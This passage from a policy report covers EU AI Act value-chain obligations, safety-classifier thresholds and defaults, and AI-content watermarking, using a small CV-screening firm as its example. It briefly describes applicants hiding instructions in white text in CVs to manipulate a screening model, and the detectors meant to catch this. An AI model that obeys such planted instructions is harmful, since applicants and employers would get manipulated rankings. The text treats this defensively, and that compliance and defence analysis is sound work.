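Schnurr proposes three channels for sharing information, depending on how sensitive it is. Suppliers would publish general facts, share more sensitive or customer-specific information directly with customers under a confidentiality agreement, and give the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party such as an auditor. Suppliers would also have to send some information unprompted, mainly notices of updates, because customers can't ask about changes they don't know about. The table applies these proposals to the CV tool.

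| The firm's obligation | What it needs from the model's supplier | Likely channel |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks to applicants | Risks the provider has found, its countermeasures, and how far it tested them | Published outline, with details shared directly |
| Check the quality of training data | Composition of the data, known gaps, results of bias tests | Shared directly, with an auditor checking how the provider obtained the data |
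| Achieve suitable accuracy | How performance varies by language or CV layout, and what makes it worse | Shared directly |
| Keep records | Logs of the model's part in each score | Shared directly, or through access to the cloud service |
| Monitor the tool after sale | Updates, new weaknesses and corrections | Sent to the firm without a request |

An auditor can help where the provider has a good reason for secrecy. It could inspect the provider's data sources and confirm that they include CVs from central Europe, without telling the firm which websites they came from. But the Act will require the firm's technical documentation to give the tool's accuracy for the groups of people it is meant for. An auditor's assurance can't replace those figures, so the firm needs either the provider's figures or enough access to produce its own.

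Sending the information to the regulator is a more doubtful option. As Schnurr points out, Article 25(4) obliges the supplier to help the system's provider, and involving an authority instead changes who benefits from the duty. A trusted third party fits the current text of the article better, because the two companies can arrange it by contract and the provider still receives the third party's conclusions.

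All this assumes that the firm can negotiate, but a firm of 20 people will probably be offered standard terms and have to accept them or look elsewhere. Schnurr expects competition to help, since firms with high-risk products will prefer suppliers that support compliance, but accepts that unequal bargaining power may prevent a fair agreement. In its 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed that unfair terms imposed by a supplier on a small firm should not be binding, but the final Act left this protection out. Standard terms can still satisfy Article 25(4) if they give the firm what it needs to comply, but a clause that only links to the public documentation would not be enough.

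### Terms that exclude high-risk use

Article 25(2) explicitly lets a supplier avoid these duties. The original provider owes no help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one, and the 2026 amendment kept that exception. If the chatbot's terms rule out high-risk uses, the logistics company that uses it to rank applicants takes on all the duties of a provider, and the chatbot's original provider doesn't have to help.

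Article 25(4) has no such exception, but Schnurr would let suppliers achieve much the same result by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of use. Schnurr argues that a company should be free to choose its markets, and that suppliers that regard the duty as uncertain or excessive might otherwise withhold their products from high-risk fields, including medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. To stop suppliers from relying on empty disclaimers, the exclusion would not protect a supplier if it has a contract concerning the high-risk system and its own conduct or the circumstances show that it knew of and accepted that use. Marketing the model to recruiters, for example, would count against the supplier.

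In late 2025, the largest providers' use policies allowed hiring tools but restricted them. OpenAI's policy prohibited automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review, and Google's had a similar rule. Anthropic's listed CV screening as a high-risk use, so a qualified person had to review the output, and the customer had to disclose the use of AI if the tool was consumer-facing. These policies change often, so the screening firm should check the version its contract refers to and any terms the cloud company adds.

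A provider whose policy permits CV screening on conditions will find it hard to claim that it excludes that use. It has plainly considered the use and accepted it, so under Schnurr's test it should owe the firm help once the two have a contract about the tool. The danger is that providers will respond by replacing a human review requirement, which gives applicants some protection, with a blanket ban that protects only the provider if nobody enforces it.

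A firm facing a genuine ban must find another model, repeat its tests and perhaps accept lower quality. If most leading providers imposed such bans, high-risk products would run on the remaining models, which might be less safe. Some firms would ignore the ban and not tell their provider that they were using the model for recruitment. These firms would be worst off, because they couldn't report a fault in the model without revealing that they had broken the terms.

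Schnurr's limit has a weakness: it depends on what the supplier knew, so a provider that bans high-risk use but never asks customers what they are building could claim not to have known. A better test would be what a reasonably attentive supplier would have noticed. A provider can't examine every small account, but it might be expected to question a customer that sends it 100,000 CVs a month.

### When a customer becomes a provider

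A company can also acquire a provider's duties for a high-risk system. Under Article 25(1), this happens if the company puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially and it remains high-risk, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. For example, if the logistics company rebuilt the CV tool to reject applicants automatically, it would probably become the provider of the altered version. The screening firm, as the original provider, would then have to give the logistics company documents and access under Article 25(2). Small firms can therefore either owe this help or be entitled to it.

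The threshold for becoming the provider of a *model*, a third of the original training computation, is much harder to reach. It is an indicative figure from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. A common approximation puts training computation at six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns in training) and each token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes:

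computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the screening firm retrains the model on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, it processes 150 million tokens. This takes 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/33,000 of the threshold. To reach the threshold in a single pass, the firm would need five billion CVs.

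The firm may not know how much computation the original training took, because the Model Documentation Form reserves this figure for the authorities. If the firm can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model below the systemic-risk tier, that is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. The firm's retraining is still about 500 times smaller than that.

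If a company modifies a model enough to count as a model provider itself, its duties as a provider cover only the modification. It has to document the new training data, for instance, but not the original developer's.

A high threshold spares thousands of small firms from paperwork meant for model developers. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, since even light retraining can weaken its safeguards. Below the threshold, nobody has to update the model's documentation, and the original provider's test results may no longer describe the retrained model. The high-risk rules will partly fill this gap for a hiring tool, because the firm must test the finished system. A firm that retrains a model for a product outside the high-risk category has no equivalent duty.

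### Guidance that has yet to arrive

Official guidance could settle much of this uncertainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* that the AI Office planned one document on which systems are high-risk and another on how the obligations apply along the value chain. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on value-chain responsibilities and on substantial modification among the Commission's tasks for 2026.

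The Commission published the classification draft on 19 May after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The value-chain guidelines don't appear to have followed by early December, and there is no sign of the voluntary contract terms that Article 25(4) invites the AI Office to develop. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 90* page uses "could" for these terms, so the Commission isn't legally late with them.

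Companies have to decide for themselves what the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in Article 25(4) means for a language model, because technical standards don't define it either. The only standard ready by October covers quality management, and according to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission hadn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The closest thing to a template comes from public procurement. The European Commission's *Model Clauses for High-Risk AI* (2025) help public bodies buy AI systems, though they carry a disclaimer that they don't represent an official position. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes a second set for systems that aren't high-risk. Both sets cover the contract between a public buyer and the company selling the finished system. If a city council bought the CV tool,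 the clauses could help it demand information from the screening firm, but the firm would still have to get much of that information from its model provider, with no template for doing so.

The firm has a year before Article 25 applies to its tool, and it may well sign or renew its contract for the model in that time. It should ask now for a clause that reopens the terms when the guidelines appear. Whatever the guidelines require, the most important terms are notice of model changes and a period when both the old and new versions are available.

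### Colorado's lighter version

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, concerned "consequential" decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by their systems. Developers also had to give deployers a statement of suitable and harmful uses, summaries of the training data, known limitations and an account of how they had tested for discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's risks, and developers had to give them the material they needed for those assessments.

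Before the law took effect, the state postponed it and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Developers must still tell deployers how to use a system properly and what its intended uses, training data and limitations are. The new law drops the general duty of reasonable care and the compulsory impact assessments and risk-management programmes. It also provides for dividing fault between developer and deployer when a decision is discriminatory.

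Colorado requires developers to give documents to the employer, whom Article 53 of the AI Act does not cover. In the CV example, the screening firm, as the developer, would have to inform the logistics company. This is useful to a recruiter who wants to know when not to trust a ranking. But without a compulsory assessment, an employer has less reason to read what it receives or ask for more. The European screening firm will at least have a specific reason to ask questions, because it has to show that its tool complies before selling it.

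## Safety classifiers and default settings

A safety classifier can do some of the work that documents leave to the downstream firm. It labels prompts or outputs as harmful or harmless, and the firm's software then blocks or flags those labeled harmful. Several providers offer classifiers for free, so price seldom stops a small firm from using one. It is harder to decide how suspicious a message must look before the software acts, and providers mostly leave that decision to the firm.

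### From message to decision

Suppose the screening firm adds a chat assistant that answers applicants' questions about the warehouse job. The check would work like this:

1. The firm chooses categories of harm from the supplier's list, such as threats, self-harm and sexual content.
2. When an applicant sends a message, the firm's software passes it to the classifier, which returns a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1.
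3. The software compares each score with a threshold that the firm has set for that category.
4. If every score is below its threshold, the language model writes a reply, and the classifier scores the reply as well.
5. If a score is above its threshold, the software blocks the text, records a flag or sends the text to a person for review.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, an online service that scores text and images, is a typical example. OpenAI's *Moderation* page defines 13 categories. The "hate" category covers only groups defined by traits such as race or religion, so abuse of chess players counts as harassment. In the page's sample result, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence. A firm that set its own threshold at 0.3 would flag it for both.

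Checking the prompt can block people who need an answer. If an applicant writes that a former manager threatened to kill them, a prompt check may block the message, while an output check would let the model reply and block the reply only if it was harmful. In Meta's internal tests of Llama Guard, its downloadable classifier, prompt checks reduced harmful results more than output checks did but also caused more refusals, according to a copy of the model card, project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. The card recommends using both for extra security, which means running the classifier twice per exchange.

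The firm's programmers also have to work around the classifier's limits. OpenAI warns that a polite refusal can trigger a flag because it mentions the harmful subject. If the assistant displays its reply word by word, the scores arrive only once the reply is complete, after the applicant has read it. The check sometimes fails and returns an error, so the firm must decide whether to let unchecked text through.

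A high score from a safety classifier doesn't necessarily mean serious harm. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the filters on its Gemini models, says the filters block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would think the second worse. A firm that wants to block only the gravest content can't do so just by raising the probability threshold.

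### Why rare harms cause so many false alarms

Three measures describe how well a classifier works at a given threshold. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful messages that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful:

precision = harmful messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged.

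Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The firm is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 700 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 41% |
| Review time, at one minute per flag | 182 hours | 28 hours |

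At the lower threshold, more than nine flags in ten are mistakes, even though the false-positive rate is only 1 per cent, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Lowering the threshold catches 200 more harmful messages but also adds 8,991 false alarms, or about 45 for each extra catch. The firm might accept that for threats of suicide but not for swearing. It can make this choice only if it knows the detection and false-positive rates at each threshold.

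A firm that gets no figures from its supplier has to measure the rates itself, and the true-positive rate is especially hard to measure. To estimate a rate of about 90 per cent to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, it needs roughly

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138 harmful messages.

If one message in a thousand is harmful, someone would have to read about 138,000 messages to find 138 harmful ones. At ten seconds each, that would take nearly ten weeks of full-time work, and the firm would have to repeat much of it for each language and category. A provider that serves thousands of customers can collect harmful examples far more easily. It could share a labelled test set under an agreement that keeps the examples from attackers, or at least publish both rates for a range of thresholds.

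Suppliers publish far less than this. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one number per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The results range from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment, so the firm can see which categories are less reliable. But the document recommends no thresholds and gives no false-positive rates. The tests date from September 2024, although OpenAI published the document in June 2026.

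Precision figures can also mislead because they depend on how much of the test material was harmful. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* reports that ShieldGemma 2, a downloadable image classifier, caught 89.7 per cent of sexually explicit test images, with a precision of 87.6 per cent. But 39 per cent of the test images were explicit. Together, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 8 per cent. On a service where one image in a thousand is explicit, the same rates would give a precision of only about 1 per cent. The drop might be smaller if real uploads are easier to judge than test images, but a firm using the classifier can't tell from the card.

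Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ShieldGemma 2* that some classifiers return only "safe" or "unsafe", although applications differ in how much risk they can tolerate. A firm using one of these classifiers can't choose its own threshold. ShieldGemma 2 returns probabilities instead. A threshold that works may stop working when the provider updates the classifier. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and that customers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate.

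A second check can reduce the false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company doing this in its own products for subjects such as biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier picks out anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model examines only that. In the example, the slower model would read the 10,890 messages flagged at the lower threshold, about 1 per cent of the total. If it kept 95 per cent of the real hits and dismissed 90 per cent of the false alarms, the firm would have 855 hits and 999 false alarms, a better result than the higher threshold achieves alone. The second check requires more computing power, and in some recent launches OpenAI has used up to 16 per cent of its total computation for such safety reasoning.

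### What suppliers offer

Microsoft and Google build filters into the services customers use to reach their models. OpenAI's endpoint is separate, so a firm can use it to check text from anywhere. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a filtering service, Bedrock Guardrails, that also works with other companies' models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) set the price of its content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* page for its European cloud lists about €0.26 for the basic tier. At these prices, checking a million short messages and their replies would cost $300 or about €520, far less than paying somebody to review the flags for 182 hours.

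The firm downloads and runs other classifiers itself. The software is free, but the firm pays for the hardware. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a single H100, a data-centre processor. A firm with five programmers could rent an H100, but someone would have to keep the classifier running.

| Tool | Price | Languages | What the customer can adapt | On by default? |
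|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free, within usage limits | Improved in 40 languages in 2024 | Thresholds, but not the 13 categories | No |
| Microsoft's filters for OpenAI models | Built into the model service | Trained and tested in eight | Severity levels and lists of blocked words | Yes |
| Google's Gemini filters | Built into the model service | Not given in the settings guide | Thresholds in five categories | No, except core protections |
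| AWS's Bedrock Guardrails | From $0.15 per 1,000 text units | Up to 60 in the Standard tier | Filter strength and forbidden topics | No |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | Free download | No classification results by language | Any written policy | No |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | Free download | Tested in English and seven others | Which of 14 categories to act on | No |
| Google's ShieldGemma 2 (images) | Free download | English | The wording of the policy | No |
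| IBM's Granite Guardian | Free download | English | The firm's own criteria, after testing | No |

To read CVs, the firm needs features that these standard categories don't cover. The applicant who hides an instruction in white text is making what Microsoft calls an indirect attack. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists a detector for such attacks, but it is off by default, while the detector for direct attacks by users is on. The firm must know that the indirect attack detector exists, switch it on and mark up each CV so that the filter can distinguish it from the firm's own instructions.

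Granite Guardian can also check whether a document supports a model's statement, so it might catch a rejection that cites a missing forklift licence when the CV lists one. Microsoft's filter should block a remark that old people shouldn't be hired, because the company gives nearly that sentence as an example of medium-severity hate. But none of these tools would detect a model giving women lower scores, because a score of 41 out of 100 contains no offensive words, and only a comparison across many applicants could show that it was unfair.

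Small firms also need tools for organising human review. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed a $27 million non-profit called ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) in February 2025. ROOST aims to build free review software, policy templates and test datasets so that smaller companies don't each have to build them. The test datasets could be the most valuable of these, because the screening firm would spend ten weeks collecting examples.

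### Unfamiliar rules and other languages

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. It has to infer the rule from those examples because it isn't given the written policy behind the labels, and changing the rule means retraining it. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy along with each piece of text. The screening firm could write "flag any message in which a recruiter asks whether an applicant plans to have children", which is serious in hiring but matches none of OpenAI's 13 categories. If the results were poor, the firm could reword the policy the same afternoon.

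OpenAI's own tests suggest that this works only moderately well. The company gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller 43.6. The original gpt-oss models scored about 32 per cent, and OpenAI's internal tool scored 52.2. Accuracy on a single policy may be much higher. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 93 per cent of the time on each would get all ten right only 48 per cent of the time. But the report doesn't give accuracy for each policy, so the screening firm can't tell how far to trust the model on any one of them.

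The same report includes two public tests scored by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' questions to a chatbot, the smaller model scored 79.9 per cent and the larger 79.3, so a firm short of money could reasonably start with the smaller one. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The model writes out its reasoning, which helps a reviewer understand a flag, but the reasoning can include invented content or cite rules that aren't in the firm's policy.

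Other suppliers are also cautious about custom rules. Google says ShieldGemma 2 is highly sensitive to the wording of the policy, and Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* page advises testing custom criteria before using them in a live product. Letting customers write their own rules makes a classifier far more useful but gives them more to test.

Language is a bigger problem for the screening firm, which also handles Polish CVs. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69 per cent of harmful outputs in English and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of harmless ones. Across seven other languages, including German, French and Hindi, it caught 43 per cent and wrongly flagged 3 per cent. It officially supports all seven of those languages, but not Polish. The figures average 13 categories equally, so results for a common category such as threats could be better or worse.

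Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters in eight languages, again without Polish, and says that they can work in others but that quality may vary. *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes AWS's filters as "ineffective" in languages it doesn't support. The basic tier can block forbidden topics only in English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *GuardrailTopicsTier*. The Standard tier supports up to 60 languages, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). It also requires the firm to let AWS process text in more than one of its regions, so the firm may need to check this against what it has promised about applicants' data.

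gpt-oss-safeguard comes with results in 14 languages, but they are for exam questions rather than for classifying text. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 83.5 per cent in German and 60.2 in Yoruba. A model that understands a language less well will probably classify it less well too, though these results can't show by how much.

Suppliers' own figures can't be used to rank their products, because each company tested against its own policy. Meta gives this as its reason for publishing no comparison with competitors. An outside benchmark such as GuardBench, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is more useful for comparison. It combines 40 datasets, some in languages other than English. *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, from IBM Research, reports that a Granite Guardian model with 5 billion parameters ranked third on GuardBench. IBM had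 cut that model down from 8 billion parameters, which made it 1.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy. But IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, so its high overall rank is weak evidence of how well it works in Polish.

A classifier can also treat some groups of people worse than others. If abusive training examples often mention a group, a model may learn to flag the group's name. OpenAI tried to correct this by adding 69,000 artificial examples, which applied sentences like "[subject] is selfish" to either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. An earlier version's average score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, but OpenAI says the bias fell only "to some degree". In hiring, this bias could itself be discriminatory, because the assistant might refuse to answer applicants who mention their religion or a disability. The screening firm should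 therefore compare false alarms between groups of applicants as well as count the total.

### What happens when nobody changes the settings

Microsoft and Google chose opposite defaults. Microsoft blocks prompts and outputs that its filters rate medium or high in severity, unless the customer changes the setting. Google leaves its adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 and later models. An older version of Google's guide listed "Block some" as the default in every category, so a firm that moves to a newer model without reading the guide could lose a filter it relied on.

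Google's reason is that its newer models are safe enough for most uses without the filters. It has also kept some protections that customers can't remove. *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, says that these cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. This division is reasonable, since hardly any legitimate product needs such material but many need to discuss violence or sex. But an app for teenagers still starts with the same settings as a crime writer's tool, and the app's developer has to remember to change them.

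Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the "off" setting also returns no safety ratings, so a firm that keeps this default doesn't find out how much harmful content its users are sending. A default that returned ratings without blocking anything would avoid this. Microsoft offers such a setting, "annotate only", for its main filters, but customers need approval to use it.

Microsoft's default setting causes problems for legitimate users. On the company's support forum, Müller (2025) described a service that transcribes psychiatric sessions for licensed clinicians in Switzerland, with patients' consent. The filters blocked material that the clinicians had to record, and a request for an exemption had brought no visible change. In another post, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a chatbot developer reported that the filter had labelled a French sentence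 about asking users whether they preferred the formal or informal word for "you" as sexual content. French is one of the eight languages in which Microsoft tested the filters. Two complaints can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a general-purpose setting can disrupt a specialised product.

Any customer can relax these filters to block only high-severity content. To switch them off, a customer needs Microsoft's approval. Microsoft says that only "managed customers" may apply, and it isn't currently granting that status to anyone new. A small clinic may therefore be unable to get an exemption that a large, established customer already has. If a provider makes a filter compulsory, it should offer a quick appeal that doesn't depend on the size of the customer's account.

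Defaults probably have a large effect on how many products use a filter. If only 50 of 1,000 customers ever change their settings, a filter that is on by default protects the users of at least 950 products, while one that is off by default protects the users of at most 50. This 5 per cent rate is invented, but Microsoft and Google could supply the real figure from their own records. Their settings guides don't include it, which is consistent with Wan and colleagues' finding that providers disclose little about usage. Google's change of default would be an especially good test, because the company could compare how many products had a filter before and after.

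The screening firm would have a filter from its first day with Microsoft. With AWS, it would have to set up a guardrail and refer to it when calling the model. A programmer could do this in an afternoon, but could also forget to refer to the guardrail when adding a new feature.

### Why protection is weaker in downloaded models

When a provider hosts a model for customers, it can run a safety classifier on its own computers, between the customer and the model. The customer can't remove the classifier, and the provider can improve it for everyone at once. An open-weight model runs on somebody else's computers, and any classifier supplied with it is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. The provider can publish an improved version, but it can't recall the copies already downloaded or make anyone install the new one.

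A downloaded model may still refuse harmful requests because its developer trained it to. But, as Williams and colleagues noted, later training can weaken that safety training. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, by retraining gpt-oss to classify text. It then tested both as ordinary chatbots, a use it doesn't recommend for the classifier. In OpenAI's harder set of conversations, the smaller version's share of acceptable responses on violent crime fell from 74 to 66 per cent after the retraining. Its score for resisting users who tried to override its instructions fell from 64 to 51 per cent. Some results improved, notably on sexual content involving minors, where the share rose from 87 to 97 per cent, and OpenAI judges the two models broadly similar. But some scores fell even though OpenAI has safety specialists and was retraining its own model for a safety purpose.

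A firm that retrains a downloaded model should therefore repeat the safety tests. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data may give longer-lasting protection, because a user who wants the missing knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it. Developers can also estimate the worst case before they release a model, since they can't withdraw it afterwards. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and decided that the estimate also held for gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI had added no biological or cybersecurity data.

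A careful firm can run Llama Guard alongside a downloaded model and get much the same filtering as it would from a rented service, but someone who downloads a model to produce abusive material won't install it. Supplying classifiers for open-weight models therefore helps responsible firms make safer products but does little against deliberate misuse, where penalising the user may be one of the few options left.

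### Whether the law requires a classifier

The AI Act doesn't give downstream providers a general right to a safety classifier. Article 53 and the duties to deployers in Colorado's new law cover only information. An acceptable use policy that forbids harassment satisfies the relevant item in Annex XII even if the provider offers no way to detect harassment.

The Act goes further for systemic-risk models, whose providers must reduce the risks they find. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice lists examples of how to do this, including filtering and providing tools for others to use. A signatory could therefore supply a classifier to its customers, but it could instead filter text on its own servers or train the model to refuse. The 2026 amendment on sexual images leaves a similar choice between safeguards.

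Article 25(4) comes closest to requiring model providers to supply a detector. From December 2027, the screening firm will have to make its tool resistant to manipulation by outsiders, which should include applicants who hide instructions in a CV. If the firm can't detect hidden instructions on its own, it could argue that a detector is among the "capabilities" its model provider must offer under their written agreement. The provider would probably reply that the firm can get a detector elsewhere, and it might well be right, because there are many on the market.

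The screening firm has weaker rights to information about a classifier than about its language model. A model that only labels text probably isn't a general-purpose model, so Article 53 wouldn't require its supplier to document it for customers. Article 25(4)'s exemption for free and open-source tools would cover Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard. So the firm might be entitled to ask how well its language model performs in Polish, but not how well a free classifier does.

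A duty to supply classifiers would therefore do little for firms that can already download one or use OpenAI's for free. It would help them more if suppliers had to publish true-positive and false-positive rates at several thresholds, for each language they claim to support, and to warn customers before changing a default. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft presumably have most of these figures already, because they had to choose thresholds for their own products. The same duty could lead developers who give classifiers away to stop doing so, so lawmakers might limit it to companies that also sell access to a model.

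## Marking and detecting AI-generated content

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of finished AI systems to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. This duty covers the screening firm, because the chat assistant it added to the CV tool writes text for applicants. The firm can hardly add the mark itself, because a text watermark has to be inserted while the model is generating the text, and the model runs on another company's computers.

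### What Article 50(2) requires

Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's guidelines on the article (2026) treat marking and detection as separate requirements, so a company that adds a hidden watermark but gives nobody the means to read it doesn't comply. The Commission approved the guidelines on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The duty applies regardless of when the guidelines are adopted, and since 2 December it has covered older systems too.

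Small companies get limited relief. The guidelines define technical feasibility by what the technology can do, regardless of the company's resources, although disproportionate cost can excuse a provider in narrow cases. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two figures and small and medium-sized ones the lower, according to an analysis on Conventus Law by Oliver Belitz, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird. A small company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000.

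The guidelines don't require marks on short strings of numbers or letters, source code, or content that only machines read, so the CV tool's score out of 100 is exempt. They also exempt standard editing, which includes spellchecking, transcription and translation, but not summarizing a CV.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to comply. It is voluntary, like the separate General-Purpose AI Code. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to put at least two layers of marking on images, audio, video, and any text contained in files such as PDFs, because no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements.

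The first layer is signed metadata, information attached to a file. The company's software records that the content is AI-generated, computes a short number from the file's contents, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, takes the Code's references to provenance standards to mean C2PA's. A forger can't easily alter signed metadata without detection, but anyone can remove it, for example by taking a screenshot, which copies the picture without the metadata.

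The second layer is an imperceptible watermark embedded in the content. In an image, it might consist of tiny changes to thousands of pixels, in a pattern that a detector can find. A screenshot preserves most of the pattern, but heavy cropping or compression leaves less of it, which makes detection less certain.

Plain text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough under the Code. The Code exempts very short text but calls for a watermark in anything over 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. The CV tool's two sentences of reasons should therefore be exempt, but a long reply from the chat assistant will need a watermark.

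One common method of watermarking text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, then nudges the model towards one half. Ordinary text takes about 50 per cent of its tokens from the favoured halves. Suppose marked text takes 60 per cent, and the detector flags anything with 55 per cent or more. In a text of *n* tokens, the share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about

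0.5 ÷ √*n*,

which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 tokens and 1.6 for 1,000. At 200 tokens, the detector would miss roughly 8 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flag a similar share of human ones. At 1,000 tokens, both error rates would be below one in 1,000. A job applicant wrongly accused of using AI for a short covering letter would have good reason to object, and the Code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and regulators.

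For other content, signatories must provide a detector free of charge, as a public specification, downloadable software or an online service. If the detector is expensive to run, companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests, but they may never charge regulators, the media, researchers or civil society organisations. The company must delete uploaded content immediately after checking it.

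### Who has to act

Conventus Law argues that a company is only a deployer if it passes prompts to a finished image service and displays the results, so the service's provider must mark the content. If the company develops a distinct system around the model and offers it under its own name, as many firms will when they improve their products, it must do the marking itself. This applies even if only its own staff use the system.

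The provider of an AI system may rely on marking by the model provider or a specialist, but it remains responsible for showing that the result complies. A provider that sells only the model has no corresponding duty to mark. Sub-measure 1.1.2 of the Code encourages signatories that provide models to build in watermarking and make it easy to integrate, and Sub-measure 2.1.1 encourages them to supply a detector before they release the model. Bontcheva and colleagues define "encouraged" as "purely voluntary". Measures that signatories must carry out are worded with "will".

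The first draft would have bound signatories that provide models, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, which notes that the final wording matches the Act's focus on systems. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* dates the change to the second draft, in March 2026. The change leaves the duty with companies that may be unable to perform it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects that companies using third-party models will often need their suppliers' help to comply.

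The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the Code's section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, but not Amazon, Midjourney or xAI. Signing commits a provider to marking the output of its own systems, but customers still have to ask whether content generated through the API carries the same marking.

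If the model is general-purpose, Article 53 should at least entitle the customer to know whether it marks images and how to detect the marks, since the customer needs this information to comply with Article 50(2). A supplier's refusal to disclose it would be hard to defend. But the supplier could satisfy Article 53 by truthfully saying that the model doesn't mark images, and the stronger right to technical help in Article 25(4) covers only high-risk systems.

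The customer's remaining option is to negotiate. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) suggests asking a supplier which types of output it marks, by what technique, whether the marks survive the customer's own processing, and what happens when the contract ends. It also describes a chain of three competent suppliers who each assume that another is doing the marking, and who learn of the omission only when the regulator complains.

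### A greeting-card app

Suppose a company of four people sells an app that turns customers' photographs into birthday cards. The app rewrites each request, sends it with the photograph to a rented image model, adds a greeting to the resulting picture and saves the card as a JPEG. The company has developed its own system, so it must mark the cards. The Commission's guidelines give almost the same example, a Christmas card with deepfakes of real people.

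If the model marks its pictures, each one comes with signed metadata and a watermark, but a greeting-card app can still ruin both. Many image-processing tools drop metadata when they save a file, and adding a greeting changes the picture, so the original signature no longer matches. The app's programmers have to copy the metadata into the finished card and sign the card with their company's own key. They also have to check that the watermark survives adding the greeting and reducing the file size.

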